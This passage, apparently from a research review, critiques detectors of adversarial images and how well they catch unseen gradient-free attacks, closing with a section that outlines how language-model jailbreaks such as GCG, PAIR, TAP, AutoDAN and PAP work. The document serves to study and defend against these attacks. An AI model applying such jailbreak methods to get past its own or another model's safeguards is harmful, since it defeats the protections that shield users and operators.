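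Ma, Li and colleagues (2018), in *Characterizing Adversarial Subspaces Using Local Intrinsic Dimensionality*, proposed a measure based on how fast the number of neighbours grows with distance from a point. If points are spread along a line, doubling the distance doubles the number of neighbours. On a plane it gives four times as many, and in m dimensions 2ᵐ times as many, so the growth rate reveals the dimension. The estimate of local intrinsic dimensionality (LID) uses the distances r₁ to rₖ from an input to its k nearest clean examples:

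LID = −1 / [(1/k) × Σ log(rᵢ/rₖ)]

Suppose a clean input in the example has four neighbours on the axis, at distances of 0.5, 1, 1.5 and 2. Its estimated LID is 1.7, which is too high for a line because it is based on only four neighbours. Attack A moves the input off the axis, so the distances become 1.12, 1.41, 1.80 and 2.24. These are more similar to each other, so the estimate rises to 2.9. Attack B produces the same distances and therefore the same estimate.

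For real networks, Ma and colleagues argue that clean images lie on a surface of fairly low dimension, while an attack can alter every pixel and so usually moves the image off that surface. The adversarial image then has neighbours from several parts of the clean data, which together span more dimensions. This should apply to Square as much as to PGD, because the argument doesn't depend on how the attack found the change.

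This reasoning should also apply to random noise, so Ma and colleagues trained their detector to treat noisy images as harmless. They perturbed each noisy image as much as its adversarial counterpart. They computed local intrinsic dimensionality (LID) from the activations at every layer of the network, using 20 neighbours from a batch of 100 clean images, and fed the results to a logistic regression. At the last layer of a CIFAR-10 network, clean and noisy images had similar LID, while Carlini-Wagner images had much higher values. The difference appeared only in the later layers.

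The *NeuroTrace* experiments lacked this comparison with noise, which is good evidence that the departure is specific to attacks. A network probably damps random noise as it passes through the layers but amplifies a perturbation chosen for its effect on the output. Gradient-free attacks also choose perturbations for their effect on the output, so LID might well rise for them too. The study did not test this, because all five of its attacks use gradients.

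Ma and colleagues also trained detectors on the fast gradient method (FGM), a family of one-step attacks that includes FGSM, and tested them on the other four attacks. They compared LID with kernel density, which measures how closely clean examples surround an input, and with uncertainty, which measures how much the network's answer varies when a random half of its units are switched off. The table gives the AUROC on CIFAR-10. BIM appears twice because one version stops at the first wrong answer and the other always takes 50 steps.

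| Measurement | FGM (seen) | BIM, early stop | BIM, 50 steps | JSMA | Carlini-Wagner |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kernel density | 0.649 | 0.692 | 0.897 | 0.857 | 0.912 |
| Uncertainty | 0.705 | 0.817 | 0.027 | 0.868 | 0.913 |
| LID | 0.824 | 0.823 | 0.916 | 0.899 | 0.933 |

The 50-step BIM is a hard case because its images end up far inside the wrong class. The uncertainty-based detector learned from FGM to treat high network uncertainty as a sign of attack. But after 50 steps of BIM, the network is more confident in its wrong answer than it usually is in a right one, so the detector ranks nearly all these images as less likely to be attacks than clean ones.

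With the same measurement, a detector trained on the 50-step BIM itself reached an AUROC of 0.973, about as far above chance as 0.027 is below it. Both attacks therefore differ from clean data in uncertainty, but in opposite directions. A rule that flagged both unusually high and unusually low uncertainty might catch both attacks, but training on FGM alone does not teach a detector to flag both extremes.

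LID detects the 50-step BIM attack well. *On the Limitation of Local Intrinsic Dimensionality for Characterizing the Subspaces* (Lu, Chen and Yu, 2018) found that it has more trouble with Carlini-Wagner when the attack must produce a confident misclassification. Lu and colleagues trained one detector for each value of κ, the attack's confidence parameter, and another on all the values together. The table shows their results on CIFAR-10.

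| κ | AUROC, trained on this κ | Attacks detected | AUROC, trained on every κ | Attacks detected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.99 | 89% | 0.84 | 45% |
| 10 | 0.94 | 65% | 0.83 | 43% |
| 20 | 0.83 | 43% | 0.82 | 43% |
| 30 | 0.83 | 43% | 0.82 | 44% |
| 40 | 0.83 | 40% | 0.82 | 42% |

The drop at high κ comes from a weaker signal rather than a failure to generalise, because each separate detector was trained on the same attack it was tested on. Training a single detector on all five κ values made detection much worse at κ = 0, perhaps because confident and unconfident mistakes change LID in ways that one logistic regression can't fit.

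An AUROC of 0.83 is less impressive than it looks if half of the harmless test images contain noise, as in Ma and colleagues' tests. A detector that could tell altered images from unaltered ones, but could not tell attacks from noise, would score 0.75. Their test procedure may also make altered images easier to spot. As they describe it, the batch of clean images used to find an adversarial image's neighbours includes the original image that was attacked, which a detector in use would not have.

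Transfer attacks are another difficulty. On CIFAR-10, Lu and colleagues' LID detector flagged only 17.7% of Carlini-Wagner images made on a different network with κ = 40. That figure somewhat understates LID's performance on successful attacks, because the target network misclassified only 15.6% of the images. Images that both fooled the target and evaded the detector made up 9.6% of the total, so the detector caught about 38% of the attacks that worked.

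### Closeness to the decision boundary

A minimum-distance attack stops just past the decision boundary, where a second small change can restore the original label. Zhao, Chen and colleagues used this in *Attack as Defense* (2021) to build a detector that attacks every input and counts the steps needed to change its label. A low count suggests that the input has already been attacked.

The first test of the idea used CLEVER, which estimates the smallest perturbation that would change a network's answer. On CIFAR-10, the average was 0.385 for clean images, 0.033 for images altered by BIM and 0.0005 for those altered by Carlini-Wagner. CLEVER took about 1,150 seconds per image, so the detector instead counts the steps an ordinary attack needs to change the answer. With BIM, the average was 14 steps for adversarial CIFAR-10 images and 65 for clean ones. Boundary, a gradient-free attack, also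 works, with averages of 252 and 744 steps.

One version of the detector trains only on clean images, so it can't learn an attack's trace. It records the step counts for 1,000 clean images and flags any input whose count is more than 1.28 standard deviations below their average, a threshold chosen to give false alarms on 10% of clean images. When it used four measuring attacks and raised an alarm if at least two flagged the input, it caught 98.5% of DeepFool images on CIFAR-10, 78.9% of Carlini-Wagner images and 70.8% of FGSM images, with false alarms on 9.8% of clean images.

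Closeness to the boundary depends on an attack's aim, not on whether it uses gradients. Boundary Attack and HopSkipJump are designed to end at the boundary, so this detector should catch them about as easily as DeepFool. Square may also end close to it, since it usually stops at the first misclassification. PGD and SPSA can end much further away if they use their whole budget. Zhao and colleagues ran only gradient-based attacks against their detector, including one transfer attack, so they did not test the prediction for gradient-free attacks.

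The two-pixel classifier from the start shows the problem with a fixed budget. The original image is 0.06 from the boundary. FGSM with a budget of 0.1 moves it to a point 0.08 past the boundary, so the adversarial image is harder to attack than the original.

FGSM was the hardest attack to detect on Zhao and colleagues' first CIFAR-10 network. Its AUROC was between 0.65 and 0.71, depending on the measuring attack, compared with at least 0.98 for Carlini-Wagner. They attribute this to the network, which was only 80.3% accurate on test images and had many clean images close to its decision boundary. Their second network was 90.5% accurate, and AUROC for FGSM with the same budget rose to between 0.87 and 0.90, which supports their explanation. If it is correct, the detector's performance depends on how well the protected model separates its classes.

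Both versions of BIM were also available for the first network, and Zhao and colleagues used the one that stops as soon as the network misclassifies the input. The 50-step version would have been a much better test of their idea.

They did examine confident mistakes, using Carlini-Wagner with κ from 0 to 8. On CIFAR-10, the number of steps needed to attack the resulting images rose from 1.4 to 34, while the L2 size of the original perturbation rose from 0.41 to 0.99. CLEVER's estimate rose from about zero to 0.13, a third of the average for clean images. An attack can therefore move an image farther from the boundary by using a larger perturbation, but that perturbation may be easier to detect by its size.

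### The statistics of the added noise

Wang and colleagues' Perturbation Forgery ignores the protected model and looks for noise in the image. It trains on noise derived from FGSM alone.

The theory behind it assumes that adversarial noise is Gaussian, or bell-shaped. Wang and colleagues argue that clean images are Gaussian, that adversarial images are too because they look like clean ones, and that the difference between them must therefore be Gaussian. The last step doesn't follow. For example, an attack could flip the sign of a standard Gaussian value when it is between −1 and 1 and leave it alone otherwise. The altered value would still be Gaussian, but the difference would be exactly zero 32% of the time, so it wouldn't be Gaussian.

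FGSM's fixed-size changes break the Gaussian assumption, but this may help the detector. A Gaussian fitted to FGSM noise keeps the average change at each pixel and the correlations between pixels but not the fixed size, so the detector can't use that size as a shortcut.

The next step is a theorem that any two attacks have noise distributions close to each other. The definition of closeness sets no limit, but the proof gives a bound on the Wasserstein distance, which is the average distance one would have to move the values of one distribution to turn it into the other. An attack with budget ε produces noise at most ε from no noise at all, so the noise distributions of two such attacks are at most 2ε apart.

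This follows from the budget alone, since two changes of at most ε can never differ by more than 2ε at any pixel, whatever made them. The same bound applies to camera noise and compression errors of at most ε. Clean images have no added noise, so they are also within ε of every attack. A region large enough to be sure of containing all the attacks therefore also contains the clean images.

Wang and colleagues then construct an "open covering", a collection of open regions that together contain every member of a set. They randomly vary the mean and spread of the FGSM distribution, and argue that with enough variations the resulting distributions cover those of all attacks. A detector that separates the covering from clean data should then catch any attack.

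A covering exists, since a single large enough region would be one. But the argument only assumes that the random variations come close to each real attack's noise, and that a detector that classifies the forged noise correctly will also classify nearby real noise correctly. Detection depends on both assumptions. Neural networks often violate the second, which is why adversarial examples exist. The theorem therefore doesn't show that the detector will generalise, and the evidence for that comes from experiments.

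For photographs, the training procedure fits a Gaussian to 1,000 examples of FGSM noise and varies it, but also combines patches of noise and masks them. The patches are only 32 by 32 pixels because larger ones would need too much memory, so the method puts several together to fill an image. It then uses masks to keep only the noise at edges inside the regions that two other models mark as important, and adds this noise to the clean image.

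Wang and colleagues tested the detector on 1,000 images per attack from a 100-class subset of ImageNet. For nine attacks that they class as gradient-based, AUROC ranged from 0.9863 to 0.9941, with 0.9912 for PGD and 0.9931 for MIM, the momentum attack. On CIFAR-10, it was at least 0.9947 for all nine. These attacks produce images far inside the wrong class more often than minimum-distance attacks do, but this doesn't affect the detector because it doesn't use the attacked model.

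They also tested five attacks that use image generators. The table gives the AUROC for these attacks with the full method and without the filter that limits the noise to edges.

| Attack | Full method | Without the edge filter |
|---|---|---|
| CDA | 0.988 | 0.987 |
| TTP | 0.968 | 0.724 |
| M3D | 0.936 | 0.698 |
| Diff-Attack | 0.922 | 0.523 |
| Diff-PGD | 0.922 | 0.555 |

Without the filter, the detector performs close to chance on the two diffusion attacks. Wang and colleagues added the masks because they knew that such attacks concentrate their changes in detailed and prominent areas, so the attacks influenced the design even though they were absent from the training data. If random variations of FGSM noise covered every attack, the filter shouldn't have mattered so much.

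None of these tests shows how well the detector handles a gradient-free attack. The generator-based attacks also use gradients, either to train the generator or to steer it. The closest candidate is AutoAttack, which includes the gradient-free Square attack and on which the detector's AUROC was 0.9941. But AutoAttack normally runs Square last, and only on images for which its gradient-based attacks failed to fool the model. Those attacks would rarely fail on the target, an ordinary ResNet-50, so Square probably produced few or none of the images used to compute that score.

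The natural attacks to add would be SPSA and Square, with the same budget of 4/255. SPSA's noise could resemble FGSM's closely enough to be detected. It is harder to predict whether Square would be detected, because its large blocks of uniform colour have few of the fine variations that the forged noise contains.

Boundary and HopSkipJump would probably be harder still, because their perturbations can be much smaller. Wang and colleagues found that a detector trained on noise from a weak FGSM attack could detect stronger attacks, but one trained on a strong FGSM attack was less reliable on weaker ones. Closeness to the boundary, by contrast, works best on small perturbations. A detector that used both measurements might therefore catch more attacks, gradient-based or not, than one that used either alone.

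Any such test should also include photographs with ordinary noise. Ma and colleagues trained their detector to treat noisy images as harmless, but in Perturbation Forgery's training data, every example of an attack is a clean photograph with random noise added. Its detector may catch many kinds of attack because it has learned to detect noise in general, in which case it would also flag a grainy photograph taken in poor light.

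## Detectors trained on one family and tested on the other

Ben Hmida and Khan tested NeuroTrace in a setup close to a cross-family test, and its results were almost perfect. They are much weaker evidence than the percentages suggest, though, because the test was probably small and the perturbations were very large.

### How NeuroTrace builds and classifies its graphs

For a CIFAR-10 image and a ResNet-20 network, NeuroTrace builds and classifies its graph of the network's activity in five steps:

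1. It summarises the activity of every channel in a convolutional layer, and of every unit in a fully connected layer, by its mean, its L2 size and how sparse it is.
2. It makes a node of each channel or unit whose activity exceeds a threshold, and drops the others.
3. It draws an edge wherever one node contributes to another in a later layer, and labels the edge with the learned weight between them.
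4. A second network updates each node three times, each time combining the node's numbers with the average of its neighbours' numbers.
5. The second network then averages over all the nodes and turns the result into a probability that the input was adversarial.

The average graph has 2,330 nodes and about 109,000 edges whether the image came from FGSM, PGD or Square, so a detector can't use the number of active parts to tell these attacks apart. Ben Hmida and Khan don't give this average for clean images, so the number might still help a detector tell attacked images from clean ones.

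The updates in step 4 let the detector respond to how activity in one layer relates to activity in the next, where they expect every attack to have a detectable effect. But step 5 averages over the whole graph, and a general rise or fall in activity would also show up in that average. Any large change to the image, including random noise, could cause such a rise or fall.

### The cross-family result

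Ben Hmida and Khan trained one detector on their three white-box attacks and tested it on their three black-box ones, then did the reverse.

| Trained on | Tested on | Accuracy | Attacks caught | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM, PGD, APGD-DLR | Square | 98.33% | 100% | 0.9989 |
| FGSM, PGD, APGD-DLR | SPSA | 98.33% | 100% | 0.9978 |
| FGSM, PGD, APGD-DLR | SIT | 98.33% | 100% | 1.0000 |
| Square, SPSA, SIT | FGSM | 100% | 100% | 1.0000 |
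| Square, SPSA, SIT | PGD | 96.67% | 93.33% | 0.9989 |
| Square, SPSA, SIT | APGD-DLR | 100% | 100% | 1.0000 |

They consider this their strongest evidence that the graphs capture something common to both kinds of attack. However, SIT is a gradient-based transfer attack, so the SIT row stays within one family, and the detector used for the three reverse rows had already trained on gradient-based examples. Only the Square and SPSA rows test a detector trained on one family against attacks from the other.

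SPSA also estimates the gradient and works within the same L-infinity budget as PGD, so a detector trained on PGD might be expected to catch it. That leaves Square as the only attack in the test that neither computes nor estimates a gradient. (The table in the paper calls APGD-DLR "Auto-Attack", after the suite it belongs to. The full suite includes Square, which would spoil the test, but the description of the set-up mentions only APGD-DLR.)

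Ben Hmida and Khan don't state how many images they used here, but judging from the reported scores, the test set probably had 30 clean and 30 adversarial images per attack. An accuracy of 98.33% is 59 correct out of 60. If the detector caught all 30 adversarial images and raised one false alarm on the 30 clean ones, then 30 of its 31 alarms were correct, which matches the reported precision of 96.77%. The AUROC of 0.9989 also fits, because 30 images of each kind make 900 pairs of one adversarial and one clean image, and 899/900 is 0.9989. A multiple such as 60 and 60 would also fit these scores.

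The results are very uncertain because the test used so few images. With one false alarm in 30 clean images, the 95% confidence interval for the false-alarm rate runs from about 0.1% to 17%. Even though the detector caught all 30 attacks, its true detection rate could be as low as 88%. The three identical accuracies don't add much confidence, because the detector probably saw the same clean images each time and made the same mistake. The reported true-positive rate at 1% false positives means little, since 1% of 30 images is less than one image.

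A small test set could also explain why the detector trained on FGSM was 96.75% accurate on FGSM, while the one trained on Square, SPSA and SIT was 100% accurate on it. If both detectors had a true accuracy of 96.75%, each would still classify 60 out of 60 examples correctly about one time in seven.

The size of the perturbations is a more serious problem, because a larger test set wouldn't solve it. The budget of up to 0.3 is almost ten times the 8/255 usual for CIFAR-10. The pixel values of CIFAR-10 photographs have a standard deviation of about 0.25, so a perturbation of plus or minus 0.3 can be larger than the variation in the image itself. A detector that only recognised very noisy images might do as well on Square as NeuroTrace did, and Ben Hmida and Khan report no control with equally large random noise to rule this out.

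They do report a comparison with CIGA, a graph-based detector from 2024. They say CIGA learns what normal graphs look like from clean images alone, so every attack is unseen. It detected 99.5% of FGSM images, 94.2% of Square, 93.6% of SPSA and 90.1% of PGD. The rates for the gradient-free attacks, Square and SPSA, fall between those for the two gradient-based ones, so there is no sign here that gradient-free attacks are harder to detect, although the question about noise applies to these results too.

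### Unseen Square against unseen Carlini-Wagner

*Provable Adversarial Detection* (Kaul, Babar and colleagues, 2026) tests a detector with more ordinary budgets. The detector compares an image's neighbours in the protected classifier's feature space with its neighbours in a second space. To map the image into the second space, the detector multiplies each pixel value by a power of ten, rounds it to the prime number just above or just below, and scales it back. A secret bit for each pixel determines which way it rounds. With two decimal places, 0.38 becomes 38, which lies between the primes 37 and 41, so the pixel ends up as 0.37 or 0.41.

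An attack should move an image into the neighbourhood of another class in the feature space but disturb its neighbourhood in the prime space much less. The detector measures this mismatch with the Gromov-Wasserstein distance, which compares the distances between points within one set to those within another, so it works even if the two spaces have different dimensions. The detector calculates six measures of mismatch, and an ordinary classifier uses them to label the image as adversarial or clean.

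Kaul and colleagues trained on FGSM and PGD images made for a ResNet-18, then tested on four attacks absent from the training data. Two of them are Carlini-Wagner and Square. The other two are a patch attack and a spatial attack, which rotates and shifts the image. They also tested MagNet, the autoencoder-based detector described earlier, and three other older detectors:

- The Mahalanobis detector measures how far an input's features are from the average features of the nearest class, relative to how much clean features vary.
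- Feature Squeezing smooths the image slightly and checks how much the classifier's answer changes.
- MetaAdvDet trains on many small detection tasks so that it can adapt to a new attack from a few examples.

The table gives each detector's accuracy, with the share of attacks it caught in brackets.

| Detector | Carlini-Wagner | Square | Spatial | Patch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prime quantization | 97.5% (100%) | 93.5% (98%) | 95.5% (99%) | 95% (100%) |
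| Mahalanobis | 71% (51%) | 88% (85%) | 86% (80%) | 91% (90%) |
| Feature Squeezing | 90% (90%) | 94.5% (99%) | 92.5% (95%) | 89.5% (89%) |
| MagNet | 60% (45%) | 45% (15%) | 48% (21%) | 45% (15%) |
| MetaAdvDet | 49.5% (69%) | 48.5% (63%) | 49% (67%) | 49% (67%) |

Crossing from gradient-based to gradient-free attacks does not seem to be the main difficulty, because only some detectors do worse on Square than on Carlini-Wagner. The Mahalanobis detector and Feature Squeezing do better on Square, by 17 and 4.5 points. Prime quantization and MagNet do worse, and MetaAdvDet is at chance on both.

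Most of the drop in accuracy for prime quantization comes from false alarms on clean images rather than missed Square attacks. If each test used equal numbers of clean and adversarial images, the figures imply that the detector wrongly flagged 5% of clean images in the Carlini-Wagner test and 11% in the Square test. That increase accounts for three of the four percentage points between the two accuracies, and missed attacks account for the other. A single trained detector would have the same false-alarm rate on the same clean images, so either the images or the detector must have differed between the tests.

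In Kaul and colleagues' settings, three of the baselines, the Mahalanobis detector, Feature Squeezing and MagNet, apparently learn little or nothing from the FGSM and PGD examples. They score each input with a fixed formula and set their threshold from a target false-alarm rate. Consistent with this, the Mahalanobis detector's accuracy here is close to its accuracy in the main experiment, which was 73.6% for Carlini-Wagner and 89.2% for Square. For these three detectors, the table shows how well a fixed formula detects each attack. Only the rows for prime quantization and MetaAdvDet test whether learning from one attack helps detect another, and MetaAdvDet failed on every attack.

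The most important cross-family result is that prime quantization caught 98% of Square images after training on FGSM and PGD. This is better evidence than the NeuroTrace result because the budgets were 4/255 or 8/255, but it doesn't show that the detector responds to something specific to attacks. Kaul and colleagues ran a check with Gaussian noise and report an AUROC of 0.99, which they take to mean that noise doesn't trigger the detector. But they don't say which images counted as positive. The score is excellent if the detector was separating attacks from noisy images, but if it was separating noisy images from clean ones, the score means that it flags nearly all noise.

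Their main experiment makes the second reading hard to dismiss. They counted rotating an image by eight degrees and changing five random pixels as attacks, and the detector caught more than 95% of each. The theory behind the detector doesn't rule out that reading either. Its lower bound on the gap between clean and adversarial mismatch grows with the size of the perturbation, whatever produced it, and can be zero.

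### How much perturbation size explains

An obvious explanation for the Mahalanobis detector's difficulty detecting Carlini-Wagner is that the attack's perturbations are small. Their L2 size was only 0.41 in Zhao and colleagues' CIFAR-10 experiments. Square's perturbations use the full budget at nearly every pixel, which gives an L2 size of about 0.87 at 4/255 and 1.74 at 8/255.

Kaul and colleagues ran several attacks at both budgets, so their other results allow a check. The table shows the percentage of CIFAR-10 attack images that the Mahalanobis detector caught. The labels don't always state the budget, so the columns are partly inferred.

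| Attack | Budget 4/255 | Budget 8/255 |
|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 60.3 | 84.5 |
| PGD | 55.3 | 95.3 |
| Auto-PGD | 49.3 | 92.6 |
| AutoAttack | 50.6 | 93.6 |
| Square | 86.5 | 91.2 |

Doubling the budget made the gradient-based attacks easy to detect rather than hard, which supports the explanation. In the same experiments, the detector caught 59.9% of Carlini-Wagner images, about the same share as for gradient-based attacks at the small budget.

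But size doesn't explain why the detector caught 86.5% of Square images and only 60.3% of FGSM images. FGSM at 4/255 also changes nearly every pixel by the full budget, so its perturbations are as large as Square's in both L2 and L-infinity. The shape of the perturbation seems to matter too. Perhaps Square's uniform blocks disturb the classifier's features more than fine noise of the same size does. If so, that disturbance makes Square easier to detect, contrary to the worry that a gradient-free attack will escape a detector built for gradient-based ones.

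Larger perturbations can be harder for Feature Squeezing to detect. At the smaller budget, it detected 83.4% of PGD images and 90.6% of Square images. At the larger budget, it detected only 69.9% of PGD images but 98.2% of Square images. A likely reason is that, with a larger budget, PGD moves the image deeper into the wrong class, where slight smoothing no longer changes the prediction. Square usually stops at its first success, so its images would stay near the decision boundary whatever the budget.

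MagNet fails on attacks from both families. In the main experiment, it caught 87.9% of PGD images but only 15.3% of FGSM images and 14.8% of Square images, while flagging about 26% of clean ones. Since FGSM is gradient-based, the lack of gradients in Square can't be what causes MagNet to miss both attacks. Testing only PGD and Square would have wrongly suggested that MagNet's problem is with gradient-free attacks.

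These patterns come mostly from one network and one dataset. The Mahalanobis detector's accuracy on Square fell from 89.1% on the ResNet-18 to 51.0%, about chance, on a vision transformer, which has a quite different design. Feature Squeezing was more consistent, doing better on Square than on PGD on both networks and on ImageNet.

### A contrary result from brain signals

Chen and Wu (2022), in *Adversarial Artifact Detection in EEG-Based Brain-Computer Interfaces*, concluded that attacks of the same type produce similar examples and attacks of different types produce quite different ones, which seems to contradict the idea of shared structure. They attacked networks that interpret EEG, the electrical activity that electrodes record on the scalp. With one dataset, the networks identified whether a person had just seen good or bad feedback, and with the other, which of four movements a person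 was imagining. Detectors trained on FGSM worked well on PGD but often did much worse on Carlini-Wagner and on black-box attacks.

However, every attack in the study uses exact gradients, so the results can't show whether detection carries over to gradient-free attacks. The study labels FGSM and PGD gradient-based and Carlini-Wagner optimisation-based, but Carlini-Wagner also computes gradients. The study's black-box attack is FGSM run on a substitute network.

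It does show how much a detector's performance depends on what it measures. Comparing a detector trained on Carlini-Wagner with one trained on FGSM, both tested on Carlini-Wagner, isolates the effect of training. The table gives the AUROC for DeepCNN, one of the three networks. Uncertainty and local intrinsic dimensionality (LID) are the measurements described earlier.

| Measurement | Feedback data, trained on Carlini-Wagner | Feedback data, trained on FGSM | Movement data, trained on Carlini-Wagner | Movement data, trained on FGSM |
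|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uncertainty | 0.775 | 0.225 | 0.631 | 0.368 |
| LID | 0.901 | 0.904 | 0.798 | 0.706 |
| Mahalanobis | 0.902 | 0.893 | 0.818 | 0.811 |

Across all three networks and both datasets, the Mahalanobis detector's score fell by less than 0.02 when it was trained on a different attack from the one it was tested on. LID's score fell by up to about 0.09. The uncertainty detector's score fell sharply in most cases. In those cases, its scores from training on the matching attack and on the other attack add up to almost exactly 1, which means that the change in training reversed its ranking of the images.

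This happens because each detector appears to rely on a single number, so training can do little more than set whether high or low values count as adversarial. The uncertainty detector trained on FGSM learned the wrong direction for Carlini-Wagner, as it did for the 50-step BIM in Ma and colleagues' experiments. The Mahalanobis detector transferred well because both attacks shifted its number in the same direction. Such a detector can learn almost nothing specific to FGSM, which keeps it from overfitting to that attack's traces but also makes it a poor test of whether a more flexible detector would learn something general.

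The Carlini-Wagner perturbations were also about a tenth as large as the FGSM ones, or smaller. On the feedback data, their average L2 size was between 1.2 and 1.4, compared with about 12 for FGSM. Some of the lower scores on Carlini-Wagner are therefore not due to the detector's unfamiliarity with the attack. On the movement data, the Mahalanobis detector scored 0.811 when Carlini-Wagner was unseen and only 0.818 when it was trained on that attack.

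The black-box results help test the size explanation, because the perturbations made on substitute networks were as large as the white-box ones. On the feedback data, LID reached an AUROC of 0.926 for FGSM images made on the target network, ShallowCNN, but only 0.632 for FGSM images made on a different network, EEGNet, even after training on transfer attacks. Both sets of perturbations had an L2 size of about 12, so LID's performance evidently depended on what the perturbation did inside the target network and not just on its size.

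The transferred perturbations had much less effect on ShallowCNN, lowering its accuracy from 68% to only 55%, so most of them didn't fool it. Chen and Wu still counted all of them as attacks in the test, though they acknowledge that weaker attacks leave weaker traces. Scoring the successful ones separately would have shown whether they are also hard to detect.

### Tests that stay within the gradient-based family

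Several recent detectors come with impressive results on unseen attacks, but the unseen attacks are relatives of the known ones.

In *Unleashing the Power of Pre-trained Encoders for Universal Adversarial Attack Detection*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025) adapted CLIP, a large model trained to match pictures with captions, to detect altered photographs of faces. They trained the detector on one attack at a time and tested it on all eight in their collection, which are all gradient-based and mostly variants of FGSM. After training on FGSM, the detector had a macro-F1 (the average of the F1 scores for clean and adversarial images) of 99.2% on PGD and 84.4% on TIPIM, an attack designed to hide a person's identity from face recognition. The TIPIM score was the lowest in the experiment.

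Doubling the budget, apparently from 5/255 to 10/255, raised that score to 98.8%. It didn't raise the score on TI-FGSM, which blurs the gradient to make its perturbations smoother than FGSM's. There, the detector trained on FGSM scored 94.4% at the smaller budget and 93.9% at the larger one. If smoother perturbations lower the score by a few points even within the gradient-based family, Square's blocks might lower it more, but Zhang and colleagues didn't test that attack.

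*FeatureLens* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes each image with 51 numbers and, like Perturbation Forgery, doesn't use the protected model. Nine of the numbers summarise the image's frequencies, meaning how much of the picture is fine detail and how much is broad shapes. Another 39 describe how sharply the brightness changes and in which directions. The paper calls these gradient features, but they are gradients of the image, not of the model's loss. The other three measure edges, texture and distance from a set of clean images. Small classifiers trained on these numbers were between 86.2% and 99.6% accurate on attacks they hadn't trained on.

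Those attacks were FGSM, PGD, Carlini-Wagner and DAmageNet, a ready-made collection of adversarial photographs. Yang and colleagues describe DAmageNet as black-box, but a black-box attack can still use gradients. Results on Square would be hard to predict. If each pixel in a perturbation has an independent random sign, half of all neighbouring pairs have opposite signs. If the perturbation is made of uniform 8-by-8-pixel tiles with random signs, only one pair in 16 does, so it adds much less of the fine detail that the frequency measurements pick up. But Square normally starts from stripes, which could stand out in the measurements of direction.

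The *FeatureLens* results also show that a threshold can fail on a new attack even when the detector's scores still separate adversarial images from clean ones. One classifier trained on Carlini-Wagner ranked nearly all the adversarial images in DAmageNet above the clean ones (AUROC 0.992), but its accuracy was only 86.2% because the threshold that suited Carlini-Wagner didn't suit DAmageNet. A defender can't correct the threshold in advance, because that would take examples of the unseen attack.

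*Detecting Adversarial Images through Response Profiles of Vision-Language Models* (Vashagh and Razavi-Far, 2026) also uses CLIP-style models, but leaves them unchanged. The detector records how strongly an image matches each of a fixed set of general text prompts. It then summarises the pattern of matches in several ways, including how far it departs from the pattern for clean images and how much it changes when the image is slightly transformed. Vashagh and Razavi-Far report that performance remains substantial on unseen attacks. The attacks are PGD, a momentum version of FGSM, Carlini-Wagner, AutoAttack and a flow-based attack, all with full access to the model. As with Perturbation Forgery, Square probably produced few or none of the AutoAttack images.

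This approach seems a good candidate for a cross-family test because it measures how an attack changes the model's interpretation of the image, not the texture of the noise. The same goes for LID and NeuroTrace. But high scores on five or eight gradient-based attacks don't show that a detector would catch even one gradient-free attack. A detector could get the same scores in all of these experiments by learning a feature that all exact-gradient attacks share and Square lacks.

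### What a sound cross-family test needs

A sound test has to separate the effect of changing the attack family from the effects of other changes. If the detector trains only on PGD with an L-infinity budget of 8/255, four unseen attacks are enough for a basic design.

| Unseen attack | Uses exact gradients | Aim |
|---|---|---|
| APGD-DLR | Yes | Fixed budget, L-infinity |
| Square | No | Fixed budget, L-infinity |
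| Carlini-Wagner | Yes | Minimum distance, L2 |
| HopSkipJump | No | Minimum distance, L2 |

Suppose a detector trained on PGD caught 95% of APGD-DLR attacks, 93% of Square, 60% of Carlini-Wagner and 57% of HopSkipJump. Switching from a gradient-based attack to a gradient-free one would then lower detection by two or three points, while switching from attacks that work within a fixed perturbation limit to attacks that seek the smallest perturbation would lower it by about 35. An experimenter who used only PGD and HopSkipJump would see one large drop and might attribute it to the missing gradients. The comparison between APGD-DLR and Square slightly favors APGD-DLR because it is so similar to PGD. Carlini-Wagner and HopSkipJump both differ greatly from PGD, so comparing them gives a fairer estimate of the effect of changing family. Adding SPSA would show whether estimating the gradient makes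 an attack easier to detect than searching without one.

The reverse experiment should use a detector trained on Square or HopSkipJump alone. Transfer attacks such as SIT belong with the gradient-based attacks or in a separate group.

Each score also needs a comparison score from a detector trained on the attack being tested. Without one, a low score could mean either that the detector failed to generalise or that the attack is hard for any detector to identify, as with Carlini-Wagner in the EEG study.

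The harmless images should include some with noise as large as the attacks' perturbations. For Square, the best match is the coin-flip version described earlier. A detector that flags the coin-flip images as often as real Square images has learned to recognise blocks. Clean and adversarial images should also go through the same resizing and compression, or the detector may learn the difference in processing.

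Experimenters should test perturbation budgets from about 2/255 to 8/255 on CIFAR-10 and report results for each, because the Mahalanobis figures show how much doubling the budget can change detection results. They should count only attacks that fooled the model and report failed ones separately.

Researchers must set the detector's threshold using only clean images and known attacks, before testing it on the unseen attack. The main result should be the share of unseen attacks detected at that threshold. They can also report AUROC, but it would not have revealed the problem with DAmageNet.

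Estimating a false-alarm rate takes far more than 30 clean images. If a detector raises no false alarms on n images, its true rate could be as high as about 3/n, so showing that the rate is below 1% takes about 300 images with no false alarms. Estimating a rate of about 1% to within 0.2 percentage points takes roughly 9,500 images, nearly all of CIFAR-10's 10,000 test images. Every attack should be tested against the same clean images, so that they can't cause a change in accuracy. The whole experiment also needs repeating on at least one network of a different type, because the Mahalanobis detector fell from 89% on Square to chance when the network changed.

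## The same question for attacks on language models

Most attacks on language models are jailbreaks, prompts that get a chatbot to answer a harmful request it would normally refuse. Gradient-based and gradient-free jailbreaks can look much less alike than PGD and Square perturbations do, so a detector that catches both probably has to use what happens inside the model.

A language model processes a prompt as a sequence of tokens, which are words or parts of words from a fixed list. An attacker can only swap one token for another, not change it slightly as they could a pixel's brightness. Text therefore has no equivalent of a small L-infinity budget, and there is no obvious way to compute a cosine between two changes to a prompt.

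### Token search and prompt rewriting

*Single-pass Detection of Jailbreaking Input in Large Language Models* (Candogan, Wu and colleagues, 2025) divides jailbreaks into token-level and prompt-level attacks. Token-level attacks change one part of the prompt, often by adding a string of tokens after the request. The best-known example, GCG (Greedy Coordinate Gradient), uses derivatives to guess which tokens would make a compliant answer more likely, then runs the model to check the guesses. The search doesn't reward sensible language, so the string is usually gibberish.

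Prompt-level attacks rewrite the whole request in readable language, and the four described here don't need gradients. PAIR and TAP use a second language model to revise the prompt in response to the target's answers. AutoDAN evolves readable prompts with a genetic algorithm, and PAP rephrases the request to make it more persuasive.

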